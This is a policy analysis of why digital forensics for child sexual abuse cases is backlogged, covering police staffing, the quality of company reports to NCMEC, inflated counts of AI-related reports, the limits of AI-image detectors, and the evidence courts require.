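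Some of this hidden demand is not worth meeting. Meir complained that officers take every device at a scene, submit them all and ask for the results at about the same time. She wants investigators to reduce the load by first deciding what evidence they need and where it is likely to be.

The UK Government published its *Government response to Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* (2026) in April. The barrister James Miller (2026) writes in *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* that ministers agreed to create a National Forensic Service within a new National Police Service, but that the change will not take full effect until 2034. The committee had wanted a national institute in the meantime to assess how much forensic work each force and private laboratory could handle. It had also asked the Home Office to make forces publish standardised data on their in-house forensic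 capacity. Miller writes that the government largely ignored the urgent short-term proposals, and quotes its reply that reform on this scale "will take time".

As a more immediate step, HMICFRS asked police chiefs and the College of Policing to develop a single method, by the end of 2026, for deciding which devices forces should submit and examine first. HMICFRS expects the method to reduce the backlog as well, but it will do so only if it leads forces to submit fewer devices.

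### More staff or better organisation?

Waits differ greatly between forces, partly because many forensic units cannot fill their posts. Computer Weekly's freedom of information requests in 2025 showed that about half the units had vacancies. Hertfordshire had 23 full-time staff and 11 empty posts. Kent had the equivalent of 36 full-time staff and needed ten more people.

Posts may be vacant because forces struggle to recruit, although forces sometimes leave them unfilled to save money. Private cybersecurity firms pay three or four times as much as the police, according to Computer Weekly, and the work is far less distressing. In research by Paul Gullon-Scott, a former police investigator, 30% of digital forensics investigators reported high to severe levels of trauma from what they had seen.

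The same requests showed that backlogs differed widely between forces. City of London Police had 76 devices waiting, none for more than a month, while Greater Manchester Police had 1,349. The Police Service of Northern Ireland had 112 devices that had waited over a year and eight that had waited over two.

The totals are a poor measure of efficiency because Greater Manchester Police serves nearly three million people, whereas the City of London force covers about one square mile. The time devices have waited is more informative. None of the City's 76 had waited more than a month, so all of them must have arrived within the last month, and the unit was keeping up with at least that many. To match this, Greater Manchester would have to start work on all 1,349 of its devices within a month. Without staff numbers and monthly submissions for both forces, nobody can tell whether the City's unit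 is better run or has more people for its workload.

Cheshire, one of HMICFRS's examples of good practice, uses an electronic planner that shows the stage each investigation has reached, so managers can see where cases are stuck. Cheshire had no overdue work when inspectors visited in 2024. But its team is well staffed, and other people prepare its case files and do most of its image grading. The planner may work well because the team has enough people to act on what it shows.

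Northumbria Police offers stronger evidence that organisation matters. Two trained assessors in its online child abuse department check devices, and several forensic investigators can do the same at the scene. Officers therefore keep fewer devices for long periods and send fewer to the forensic unit. Two posts are a small investment for a whole force, although HMICFRS did not publish waiting times from before and after the change. On-scene triage also requires training, so even this improvement depends on skilled staff.

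Durham's police force organises its forensic laboratory well but still investigates badly. HMICFRS praised an agreement under which the forensic unit must finish examinations for online child abuse cases within nine months, and can examine a device the same day in a high-risk case. The unit works seven days a week, its staff attend searches, and one detective inspector is responsible for both the unit and the investigators. Nine months is still a long time for a victim to wait, and the inspectors' decision to hold it up as an example suggests that other forces take longer.

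In January 2026 inspectors returned to Durham for two weeks to examine how the force protects children. They rated its response to children at risk as good but said the quality of its investigations needed to improve, according to the Durham Police and Crime Commissioner's *PCC accepts Child Protection Report and says more work needed* (2026). The inspectors looked at six cases of online child sexual exploitation, and Police Professional called the findings in this area "deeply troubling".

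HMICFRS said that Durham Constabulary had enough officers and staff to provide an effective safeguarding service, but that the force could not be sure everyone investigating online exploitation had the right knowledge and skills. It also said the force needed to make better use of its powers to identify and pursue offenders. The force, by contrast, said it needed more resources and better data analytics. It added that its charging rate for child sexual abuse was consistently well above the national average.

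A lack of skills seems a more likely cause of Durham's trouble with these cases than a slow laboratory or a simple shortage of staff. However, six cases are too few to characterise a force, and the inspectors' remark about staffing was about safeguarding in general. HMICFRS also told Staffordshire to improve how it investigates online child sexual exploitation, according to Police Professional's *Staffordshire Police needs to improve how it investigates and responds to children*.

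### Fraud, hacking and the American comparison

Forensic units also examine devices from fraud and hacking cases, so a laptop from a company that lost money to a cloned voice joins the same queue as a phone from a suspected child abuser. Paul Gibson, who leads on forensics for the National Police Chiefs' Council, told the Lords committee that almost every police investigation now involves digital forensics.

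A laptop from a fraud case will often be near the back of the queue for examination. Investigators told Computer Weekly that they prioritise cases in which public safety is at risk and cases about to go to trial. A fraud case may meet neither condition, and it will have no trial date if prosecutors need evidence from the laptop before they can charge anyone. The national backlog figure does not separate fraud or hacking from other crimes, so it does not show how long these cases wait. City of London Police leads the national response to fraud, and its short queue suggests that such cases can move quickly in a force that specialises in them.

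In the United States, the Internet Crimes Against Children (ICAC) task forces do much of the sorting themselves. The Los Angeles task force received 37,817 tips in 2024, according to the California State Assembly, nearly twice as many as the NCA sent to all 43 police forces in England and Wales. The NCA triages reports before passing them on, and in 2023 it sent about one referral for every six reports it received. The Los Angeles task force recorded fewer than one investigation for every five tips.

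The two systems may therefore discard a similar share of reports, but in Los Angeles the task force has to do more of the reading, and how long that takes depends partly on the quality of what companies send. An American unit can be overwhelmed before it seizes any phones, so a short queue at an American forensic laboratory could mean that detectives are stuck reading reports.

### How much of the load comes from AI

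Very little of this evidence measures AI. HMICFRS says AI is already part of online child abuse investigations but does not count the cases. In her evidence to the Lords, Meir described deepfakes mainly as an emerging risk to the reliability of evidence and did not cite them as a reason for the backlog.

The dates also suggest that AI did not create the shortage. The backlog was already near its present level in 2019, and tools that generate realistic images from a written description became widely available only in 2022. Reports to the NCA nearly tripled between 2019 and 2023, and much of that growth must have had other causes. AI may have contributed more to the jump in referrals in 2024, but the published totals do not separate AI cases from others.

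AI-generated images could still take up a disproportionate share of police time. A newly generated image has no match in the Child Abuse Image Database, so an officer has to grade it, and specialists may try to find the child. To protect officers' mental health, national guidelines limit grading to four hours a shift. At ten seconds an image, one officer would need seven shifts to grade 10,000 new images.

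## Are the reports reaching investigators usable?

A weak tip from a company takes up American detectives' time before any case exists. In 2025 the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports, and companies sent all but about 170,000 of them, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. About 77% of all the reports concerned users outside the United States. NCMEC passes those to foreign police, so weak tips can also reach investigators in Britain and elsewhere.

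### From a company to a local detective

Suppose a man in Ohio uploads an abuse image to a social network. The company may find it through hash matching, image-recognition software or a complaint from another user. It then files a CyberTipline report, often automatically. NCMEC checks the file against those its analysts have already labelled and tries to work out where the man is. If he appears to be in Ohio, the report goes through an ICAC task force there to a local officer, who decides whether to pursue it. If so, the next step is usually a legal demand to the internet provider for the customer's name.

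Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* draws on interviews with 66 people in industry, policing and civil society. They found a report easier to act on if it included:

- The account, and the IP address from which the user uploaded the file. An IP address identifies an internet connection, so it points to a provider and a rough location.
- The time of the incident. Providers reassign addresses, so police need to know who had this one at that moment.
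- The file or chat itself. A hash alone is not enough.
- Anything the company knows about the victim, including a location.

Several customers can share one IP address, and port numbers help police tell their devices apart. Meta (2026) wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that it had sent port numbers as well as IP addresses since January 2025.

A report with all these details can still be hard to use. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the company has already viewed it. Companies that report hash matches automatically spare their staff from looking at abuse images, but NCMEC then cannot open the files to check them, and police may need a warrant to do so. Companies also had to keep reported material for only 90 days until Congress extended the period to a year in 2024, so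 they had often deleted it by the time police asked for it.

Meta's letter describes another way an investigation can stall. Meta's software sometimes classified users who claimed to be adults as children, but the company's reports did not explain why. Police told Meta that they could not get a judge's permission to request records based on those reports. In March 2025, Meta began explaining the software in its reports and including the user's profile text.

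NCMEC linked 1.9 million of the 2025 reports to a particular US state, an average of about 31,000 for each of the 61 task forces. More than 10% of company reports had too little information to show where the offence occurred. NCMEC makes those available to federal agencies but has no local force to send them to.

### What the 1.5 million AI reports contained

NCMEC counted 4,700 reports with a link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Many people took these figures as a measure of AI-generated CSAM. The breakdown in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* shows why they are not:

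| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of AI training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file and writing a prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file in an AI tool, without a prompt | over 145,000 |
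| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | over 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | over 133,000 |

The categories fall about 70,000 short of the total, a gap that NCMEC leaves unexplained.

Amazon had checked images and videos from the public web against a list of known CSAM before training its models on them. Some hash-matching tools accept near matches to catch cropped or resized copies, but a loose setting, which Amazon chose, also flags innocent pictures. When its staff later checked the 1,098,047 matches, they confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, about one in 250, and Amazon retracted the rest. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*.

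The misunderstanding began in July 2025, when the New York Times reported NCMEC's count of 485,000 reports for the first half of the year. At least 78% of those reports involved no AI-generated CSAM. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn blames the reporting form as well as Amazon. She explains that the form had a single box marked "Generative AI". According to the form's technical documentation, the box meant that a file was believed to be AI-made, but companies also ticked it for written prompts, old abuse images that users had uploaded to a chatbot, and training data.

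Pfefferkorn also criticises NCMEC for not correcting the error. An NCMEC blog post that autumn described an "alarming increase" without saying what the reports contained, and publicity for a Senate bill cited the newspaper's story. NCMEC replied that it was rebuilding its systems to allow more detail, but that companies would still decide what to send. Amazon had supplied neither the files nor their hashes, and NCMEC had learned of the false positives only the week before. Even after the correction, in March 2026, Grassley (2026) cited NCMEC's count of 440,419 AI-related reports for those six months in a passage about soaring AI cases.

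Pfefferkorn went too far, however, in concluding that there had never been a massive increase. Excluding Amazon's reports, the categories in NCMEC's later breakdown total about 330,000 reports, roughly five times the 2024 total from all companies combined. NCMEC classes 182,000 of them as involving offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made CSAM. The number of offenders may have grown more slowly than the number of reports, because AI companies were also reporting more. xAI alone sent over 135,000 reports in 2025, though the published totals do not show which categories they fell into.

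NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. Companies had marked only about 11,000, although the reporting form had let them do so since October 2023. An officer who relied on the company's label would have missed most of the AI-generated files that NCMEC recognised. Even if all 158,000 had arrived in 2025, they would have been about 1% of the 14.6 million files that NCMEC labelled that year.

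### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that the charity found 8,029 criminal AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Its analysts looked at these realistic files and judged them illegal under British law, so the total has almost none of the ambiguity of a count based on ticked boxes. But it covers only what the public reports to the IWF and what its analysts find in their own searches, and the IWF acknowledges that the total depends partly on where they look.

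The size of the increase also depends on whether reports or files are counted. The 8,029 files came from 491 reports, up 154% from 193 the year before. The number of files rose by only about 15%, since the IWF's two-year total of 15,036 implies about 7,000 in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so still images fell by about a third. The IWF's analysts think offenders may have moved from images to video as better tools became available. Neither the IWF nor the NCMEC figures can show how much AI-generated CSAM exists. The IWF figures are better evidence of what offenders are making, while the NCMEC figures are better evidence of what companies are sending to NCMEC.

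### The tips that reach local police

Amazon's reports probably distorted the statistics more than they took up detectives' time. They contained no location, so NCMEC could not send them to a local task force. Meta's reports are a bigger burden on local police. The company sent nearly 11 million in 2025, over half of the total, and NCMEC does not list it among the companies that usually omit a location.

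In February 2026 Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told the jury in New Mexico's child safety lawsuit against Meta that the company had repeatedly reported the same viral images and memes. Other tips concerned hacked accounts but identified only the original owner, which led police to dead ends. McNulty had warned Meta in 2023 that its reports lacked credibility with police. About two-thirds of ICAC units were refusing Meta's reports at the time, according to *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026). McNulty also testified that the reports had improved over the previous two years.

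New Mexico officials called many of Meta's tips "trash". Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, told the court in March that federal reporting law caused the excess tips (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*).

In its letter to Grassley, Meta also says that NCMEC caused some of the trouble. In September 2025 the two organisations created a category for sexual messages to children with no aggravating features. NCMEC was supposed to hold these reports as information instead of sending them straight to task forces, but a coding error at NCMEC sent them anyway. Meta says it discovered the error in January 2026, and that correcting it cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching task forces by about 45%.

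Many of the remaining tips still did not lead to an investigation. Police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because they had too little information to open one, according to The Washington Times (2026), which drew on a letter from NCMEC to Grassley. NCMEC relies on police to tell it what happened to a report, so these percentages may not hold for reports on which it heard nothing.

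Companies could often have supplied the missing details. At first, more than 90% of xAI's reports were unusable to police. After NCMEC visited xAI and then complained to X Corp., xAI resubmitted all its past reports with fuller user information, including locations, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Amazon told Bloomberg in January 2026 that it lacked the data for an actionable report. By April, it had given NCMEC the web addresses it could find for the confirmed files (Amazon, 2026). It now has people check matches before it reports them, and its reports include the file and its source.

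In August NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies he had questioned had "significantly" improved their reporting (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026)). His office credits the investigation, but xAI had resubmitted its reports and Meta had found the routing error before he opened it in April. The summary of NCMEC's letter gives no new figure for the share of tips that police can use. The growing number of reports may also offset some of the improvement. By the time Grassley published the companies' replies in June, xAI had sent over 127,000 reports in 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*.

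### When better reports are worth as much as more staff

A hypothetical task force receives 3,000 tips a month, of which 20% are usable. Two officers triage them, each with 150 hours a month for the work. At 12 minutes a tip, they read 1,500 tips, half of what comes in, and find 300 usable ones.

| Invented example | Tips received | Minutes per tip | Share usable | Tips read | Usable tips found |
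|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3,000 | 12 | 20% | 1,500 | 300 |
| A third officer | 3,000 | 12 | 20% | 2,250 | 450 |
| Companies add missing locations | 3,000 | 12 | 30% | 1,500 | 450 |
| Companies set tips out more clearly | 3,000 | 8 | 20% | 2,250 | 450 |
| Companies stop sending half the useless tips | 1,800 | 12 | 33% | 1,500 | 500 |

When more tips arrive than officers can read, the number of usable tips they find is the number they can read (their total time divided by the time each tip takes) multiplied by the share that are usable. Raising the usable share by 50% therefore helps as much as giving officers 50% more time. If companies set tips out more clearly and stopped sending half the useless ones, the two officers would read every tip, find all 600 usable ones and have 60 hours left over.

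The Stanford interviews suggest that reading a tip, as officers do in the example, may not be enough to tell them whether it is useless. An officer may have two reports, each about a person who uploaded one image. One leads nowhere, while the other uncovers a child whom the uploader is still abusing, and nothing in either report would have shown which to investigate first. Links between reports about the same person might solve this, though more complete forms would not. The researchers found that NCMEC had been slow to build such links, partly because technology companies hire away its staff.

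If the task force's detectives can investigate only 300 cases a month, however, finding 450 usable tips lets them choose better cases but not finish more.

### Why companies send weak reports

U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended companies' duty to report CSAM to cover the online enticement and sex trafficking of children. It raised the maximum fine for the largest services from $150,000 to $850,000 for a first knowing failure to report, and from $300,000 to $1 million for a repeat. Companies' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

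The law is much less strict about what a report contains. Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers* records that, under a 2018 amendment, the details are "at the sole discretion of the provider". A company can therefore be fined for knowingly withholding a report, but not for leaving out the location. Reporting is also the safer choice when staff are unsure whether something must be reported, which supports Sinha's point.

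The law also gives companies little choice but to report memes, because an abuse video shared out of outrage or as a joke is still CSAM. Since March 2024 Meta has bundled reports of the same viral material, which NCMEC expected to reduce the total. Souras told Congress on NCMEC's behalf that reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Much of that fall reflects the new counting method, so it is not evidence that abuse declined.

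But the law did not require Amazon to report a million unchecked matches. Companies have no duty to scan, as PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* notes, and the duty to report depends on actual knowledge. At ten seconds a file, checking every match would have taken about 3,050 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people. Amazon did eventually check them, but only after NCMEC had received the reports.

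Congress could require companies to include certain details, but the Constitution limits how far the government can direct them. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that NCMEC is a government entity or agent. If NCMEC told companies what to look for, a court might treat their scans as warrantless government searches and exclude the evidence. NCMEC has therefore hesitated even to publish best practices, and the Stanford researchers suggested that another non-profit should list the most useful fields. A law that only required companies to attach information they already hold may be easier to defend in court, because it would not require them to search for anything. It could still help a great deal, since only 4% of Grindr's reports in 2025 included a location. After Grassley's inquiry, the company promised to resubmit about 54,000 of those reports with more location data.

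## Can investigators tell what is AI-generated, and prove it?

Even when a company's report is complete, an investigator still has to find out whether the child in the picture is real. If so, the child may still be in danger. The answer can also affect what prosecutors can charge, although this differs between countries.

In England and Wales, a realistic indecent image of a child is illegal whether a camera or an AI model made it, because the law also covers "pseudo-photographs". The offences of creating and sharing intimate images of adults also apply to both real and AI-generated images. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the United States, where the Supreme Court held in 2002 that wholly synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict an identifiable child. American prosecutors may therefore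 have to prove that a child is real, which prosecutors in England and Wales usually don't have to do. The police still need to know whether the child is real so that they can find her.

### Recognising known images

Hash-matching software computes a short code, or hash, from each file and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different cryptographic hash, so a match shows that two files are, for practical purposes, identical. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when someone resizes or compresses a picture. One simple version shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the others. If the resulting 64 digits differ from a listed hash in only a few places, the software reports a match. Amazon's million mistaken reports came from a setting that allowed too many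 differences.

A newly generated image has no match because nobody has yet added its code to the list. Once an analyst adds it, the software can find later copies as easily as it finds copies of a photograph. A match can show whether AI made the picture only if someone has already worked that out and recorded it.

To find new abuse images, companies use classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise what a picture shows. OpenAI, for example, has checked uploads with both hash matching and a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation. In November 2026 it released its own classifier, which has a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. In a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection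 Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). These figures don't show how well the classifier distinguishes real children from generated ones.

OpenAI also published details of its evaluation, which is rare. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms had relied on "fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers" to find new abuse images.

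### How well detectors work

Developers train AI-image detectors on real and generated pictures to pick up statistical differences between them, such as faint patterns in the noise. The detector scores each new picture and labels it AI-generated if the score is above a threshold.

Detectors often fail on pictures from generators that were missing from their training data. Compression, screenshots and photographs of a screen can also remove the patterns detectors rely on. Many standard tests use clean pictures straight from the generator, so they may not reflect performance in real use, according to *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026). Some tests also contain accidental clues. In GenImage, a common test set, real and generated files differ in compression, so a detector can score well by picking up that difference instead of signs of AI generation. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reduces this problem by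 compressing all the generated images the same way.

*Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found that most recent detectors did well on a standard test, where the best was right 99.6% of the time. On pictures that differed from the training data in content and processing, most were right only 46% to 75% of the time. The study's own detector, PE-SMP, scored between 95% and 98% on those pictures after training on images from a single generator. However, its developers chose the tests, and older detectors beat it on images from the popular generator Midjourney in another comparison.

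Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight*, found that specialised detectors missed many fakes outside the laboratory. A simple detector built on a newer general-purpose vision model improved accuracy by more than 20% with the same training images. But these vision models had already been trained on other pictures, and some had learned to associate synthetic images with phrases such as "AI-generated". They therefore warn that a fair test needs pictures unlike anything in a model's entire training history. Police cannot easily check whether test pictures meet that standard for a commercial product.

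Other researchers have tried to remove the clues that are specific to one generator. In *Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening*, Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues (2026) filtered the noise in images before training, which improved detection on unfamiliar generators by 12.6% on average. A detective would still need to know how often the detector is wrong.

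A single accuracy figure can obscure which kind of mistake a detector makes. *Where Detectors Fail* compares eight detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on real and fake images. A detector that recognises every real image but only half the fakes scores 75%, and so does one that recognises every fake but wrongly flags half the real images. In child abuse investigations, the first detector's mistakes would lead police to search for children who do not exist, while the second's could lead them to ignore real victims.

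The academic paper *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) evaluated a range of detection methods on 10,000 real and generated images from four social media platforms. It identified image size as one problem, because detectors typically work on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, while pictures online can have several million pixels.

Police have also tested detectors, in a national pilot that Greater Manchester Police helped set up. The pilot tried various detectors on finished cases, a sensible choice because investigators can compare a detector's answers with what they already know. Rackham called the results "mixed" in 2025 and gave no error rates. In February 2026 the Home Office told Parliament in a written answer, *Disinformation* (2026), that its new framework for evaluating detectors would measure both kinds of error, resistance to deliberate evasion,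 and ease of use in investigations with many files.

Courts, like police, need tools to detect AI-generated evidence. Maura Grossman co-directs a Canadian team that is building a free tool in which several algorithms vote on whether evidence is AI-generated. Loriggio (2026) reports in *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* that Grossman had tried the tool twice in real-life situations by October 2026, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be helpful.

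People cannot reliably identify AI-generated material by looking closely. Rackham recommends checking details such as shadows, but Jake Moore, a former police forensic examiner, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that he had put another person's face over his own in CCTV footage, and that nobody could have spotted the change by eye, even by zooming in (*Forensic science*, 2025).

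### Why a good detector can still be mostly wrong

Suppose police have 10,000 images, 2% of them fake. Their detector flags 95% of the fakes (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the real images (its specificity).

| Invented example | Flagged as fake | Cleared as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake images | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Real images | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All images | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

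Only 28% of the flagged images are fake, because real images far outnumber fakes and the detector wrongly flags some of them. If half of the 10,000 images were fake, it would flag 4,750 fakes and 250 real images, so 95% of its flags would be correct. A flag is therefore more likely to be correct if the image comes from the computer of someone known to have used an AI image generator.

Officers who accept the detector's result on the ten fakes it missed may spend weeks searching for children who do not exist. If they accept its result on the 490 real images it labelled as fake, they may dismiss evidence that a real child is being abused.

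A second detector would help if it made different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and their errors were independent, about 180 fakes and 25 real images would be flagged by both, so 88% of their joint flags would be right. But detectors trained on similar images may fail on the same ones, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence.

Google now tags likely AI-generated files in its reports to NCMEC. Brooks (2026) reports in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* that Google tagged about 50,000 files in 30 days, around 6% of those it analysed. Brooks gives no error rates, and the share of tags that are correct depends heavily on them. If the system had the error rates in the table, a tagging rate of 6% would mean that only about 1% of the files were AI-generated and that more than 80% of the tags were wrong. If it wrongly tagged only 0.5% of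 real images, about 8% of the tags would be wrong. Google says that the tags give investigators context and are not a final determination.

A child may have been harmed even when a file is correctly tagged as AI-generated. The IWF says that AI-generated CSAM often draws on real children's faces or bodies. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) points out that offenders can also use AI to alter a photograph of real abuse, which may erase details that investigators need to find the child or the location. Google's tag covers images made partly or entirely with AI, so an officer who left every tagged file until last could miss these children.

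### Watermarks, signed records and faces

Some AI models add a watermark to each picture, a faint signal that identifies the model. The watermark is evidence of which model made the picture. If the picture is on a suspect's computer, the watermark can also help show that the suspect created it rather than downloading it, especially if the same model is on the computer. But many images have no watermark, and someone who downloads a model can alter it. Mai and colleagues report that research is divided on whether further training removes the watermark.

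A camera or editing program can instead attach a signed record of a file's origin and later changes. If somebody alters the picture or the record, the signature no longer matches. An intact record shows which device or program signed the file, but it cannot show that the scene was genuine, since a camera can photograph a fake on a screen. A missing record proves nothing, because a screenshot does not copy the record and offenders already commonly strip such data from their files. In February 2026 the UK government was still examining the robustness of methods for telling real media from AI-generated media, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Internet* (2026).

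Face-comparison software can suggest who appears in an image by measuring how similar two faces are. A face swap deliberately uses a real person's likeness, but a wholly generated face may resemble someone by accident. Mai and colleagues found no official guidance on how closely a generated face must resemble a real person before that person counts as identifiable. They cite research on six synthetic-face systems in which software matched generated faces to real people in the training data. Human reviewers found that some of the matches contained no visible face, and they disagreed about whether others looked alike.

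Examiners can also identify people in photographs by comparing tattoos, skin marks and hand vein patterns, but it is unclear whether AI models reproduce these features accurately enough for the comparison to work. In many adult cases, the victim has already recognised herself and gone to the police, so face comparison matters more when police find the image first.

### Evidence on a suspect's device

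A suspect's computer may hold evidence of how he made an image. Such evidence is often more useful than a detector's score because it can link the image to a person and show his intent.

| Trace | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Source photograph | Which real person the image came from | The suspect may have deleted it |
| Prompt | What the suspect asked the AI model to make | It may be missing, or may not match any saved image |
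| Model file | That he had the means to make such images | Many models also have lawful uses |
| Chats | Who wanted the image, and why | They may be encrypted or deleted |

Model files became more important in Britain when the Crime and Policing Act 2026 outlawed programs made with the intention of creating CSAM. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions yet under this law or similar American ones. Showing that a model can make abuse images doesn't prove that anyone built it for that purpose, since general-purpose models can make explicit images too. Prompts, file names or an advertisement for the model could provide evidence of intent.

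The offender may also combine several lawful tools. A general image editor and a small add-on file that reproduces one person's face could make intimate deepfakes of that person together, though neither does so alone. The add-on, called a LoRA, adjusts an existing model. A user can train one at home from a few pictures.

Investigators might try to prove that a model was trained on abuse images by using membership inference, which tests whether a particular picture was in the training data. Current methods do not consistently achieve the very low rate of false accusations that courts would need, although they work better on small add-ons to a model. The examiner also has to know which picture to test for. Recovering pictures directly from a model is even harder. In one experiment that Mai and colleagues cite, researchers tried 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated training images and recovered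 only 109 near copies.

Researchers have found a way to screen some add-ons without producing more abuse images. They feed random noise through the model and look for patterns in its internal activity that are typical of add-ons made for CSAM. The method could help examiners decide which files to investigate, but researchers don't yet know how well it withstands deliberate evasion.

### The Hugh Nelson case

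Greater Manchester Police first learned of Nelson, who made abuse images to order from ordinary photographs of children, through a National Crime Agency investigation into the use of AI in child exploitation. Police arrested him in June 2023. The customers who sent him the photographs were mostly the children's fathers, uncles, family friends or neighbours.

The first examination of his devices led to five charges, to which he pleaded guilty in July. Officers kept looking, and in February 2024 prosecutors added 11 charges, including three of encouraging the rape of a child under 13, based on messages he had exchanged with three people. He was sentenced to 18 years in prison and a further six years on licence, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who used AI technology to create child sexual abuse images jailed*.

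An AI-image detector would have contributed little because the pictures looked like cartoons and were obviously made on a computer. Police needed to know which ones came from photographs of real children. They found out from the chat logs and by running the modelling program themselves, with advice from its developers. This worked for some images even when the original photograph was missing. Officers identified children in the images and found others at risk through the offender's online contacts, according to Business Manchester's *Man who made AI child abuse images jailed for 18 years* (2024).

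This evidence also changed the charges. Police could link 1,807 images that Nelson had made, and 119 that he had distributed in eight chats, to real photographs, so they could classify them as indecent photographs. Rackham describes the outcome as case law for other forces, but a future defendant could still contest the classification because Nelson pleaded guilty and a Crown Court decision does not bind other courts. Police cannot rule out that some of the images they could not trace were modelled on real children.

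### What courts ask of the evidence

A court should rely on a forensic method only after it has been validated, which means tested on examples whose true answers are known. An AI detector should be tested on images like those in the case, from similar generators and with similar compression. A detector that scores 99% on clean pictures may be much less accurate on a screenshot from a messaging app. Such tests are hard to arrange outside the police because the law generally bars researchers from using real abuse material, so they have to test their tools on substitutes.

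In England and Wales, forensic laboratories also seek accreditation, in which an outside body checks that they follow documented and tested procedures. Steve Rick, whose company analyses mobile phone data, told the Lords committee that accreditation had forced his company to write down its methods and test them repeatedly. He knew of no police force in England and Wales that had sought accreditation for locating phones from network records, a much more established technique than AI detection.

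Sarah Morris, a professor of digital forensics, agreed with the purpose of accreditation but warned that following a procedure does not guarantee a correct interpretation. In the invented example, a laboratory could run the detector perfectly and still tell a jury that a flagged image was 95% likely to be fake, when the true figure was 28%. Morris also said that the cost of accreditation had driven out independent experts, many of whom worked for defendants.

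The defence needs these experts to challenge the prosecution's findings, and it needs disclosure of the material behind those findings, such as the original file and the detector's version, settings and known error rates. A barrister at Doughty Street Chambers told the Lords committee that many prosecution experts refuse defence work because it pays too little. Prosecution experts also often hold the exhibits, which slows independent examination. Rick was more positive and said defence teams use digital experts in most cases.

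US federal courts already apply Rule 702 to experts who rely on AI. The rule requires sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. It leaves a gap when someone who merely "pressed the button" presents the output without understanding how the system works. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a proposed Rule 707 that would apply the same standards to such evidence.

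After public comments, the committee redrafted the proposal in May 2026. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced it, and would have to give the other side reasonable notice. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof of reliability. Some commenters thought the rule premature, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

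Proposed Rule 707 is not in force. In June the committee above Furman's sent it back for more work, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start more than three years away. The judges are separately studying how to handle deepfakes presented as genuine evidence. If they adopt Rule 707, a police force that buys a detector will usually also need an expert who can defend its results in federal court.

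### Better science, better buying or better training?

The Lords committee's February 2026 report warned that the justice system was not equipped to use AI, Computer Weekly reported. Witnesses had told the committee not to expect a tool that could reliably identify deepfakes. Morris called detection "cat and mouse", because forgers start looking for a way round each new detector as soon as it comes out. Rick said some police forces had used AI to translate Albanian, but early work found that gangsters' slang differed from the standard language.

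When investigators have a new image but no suspect or device, the main gap is in the science. More licences for a detector that fails on images from unfamiliar generators will not make its results reliable, and training can only teach officers when to distrust them.

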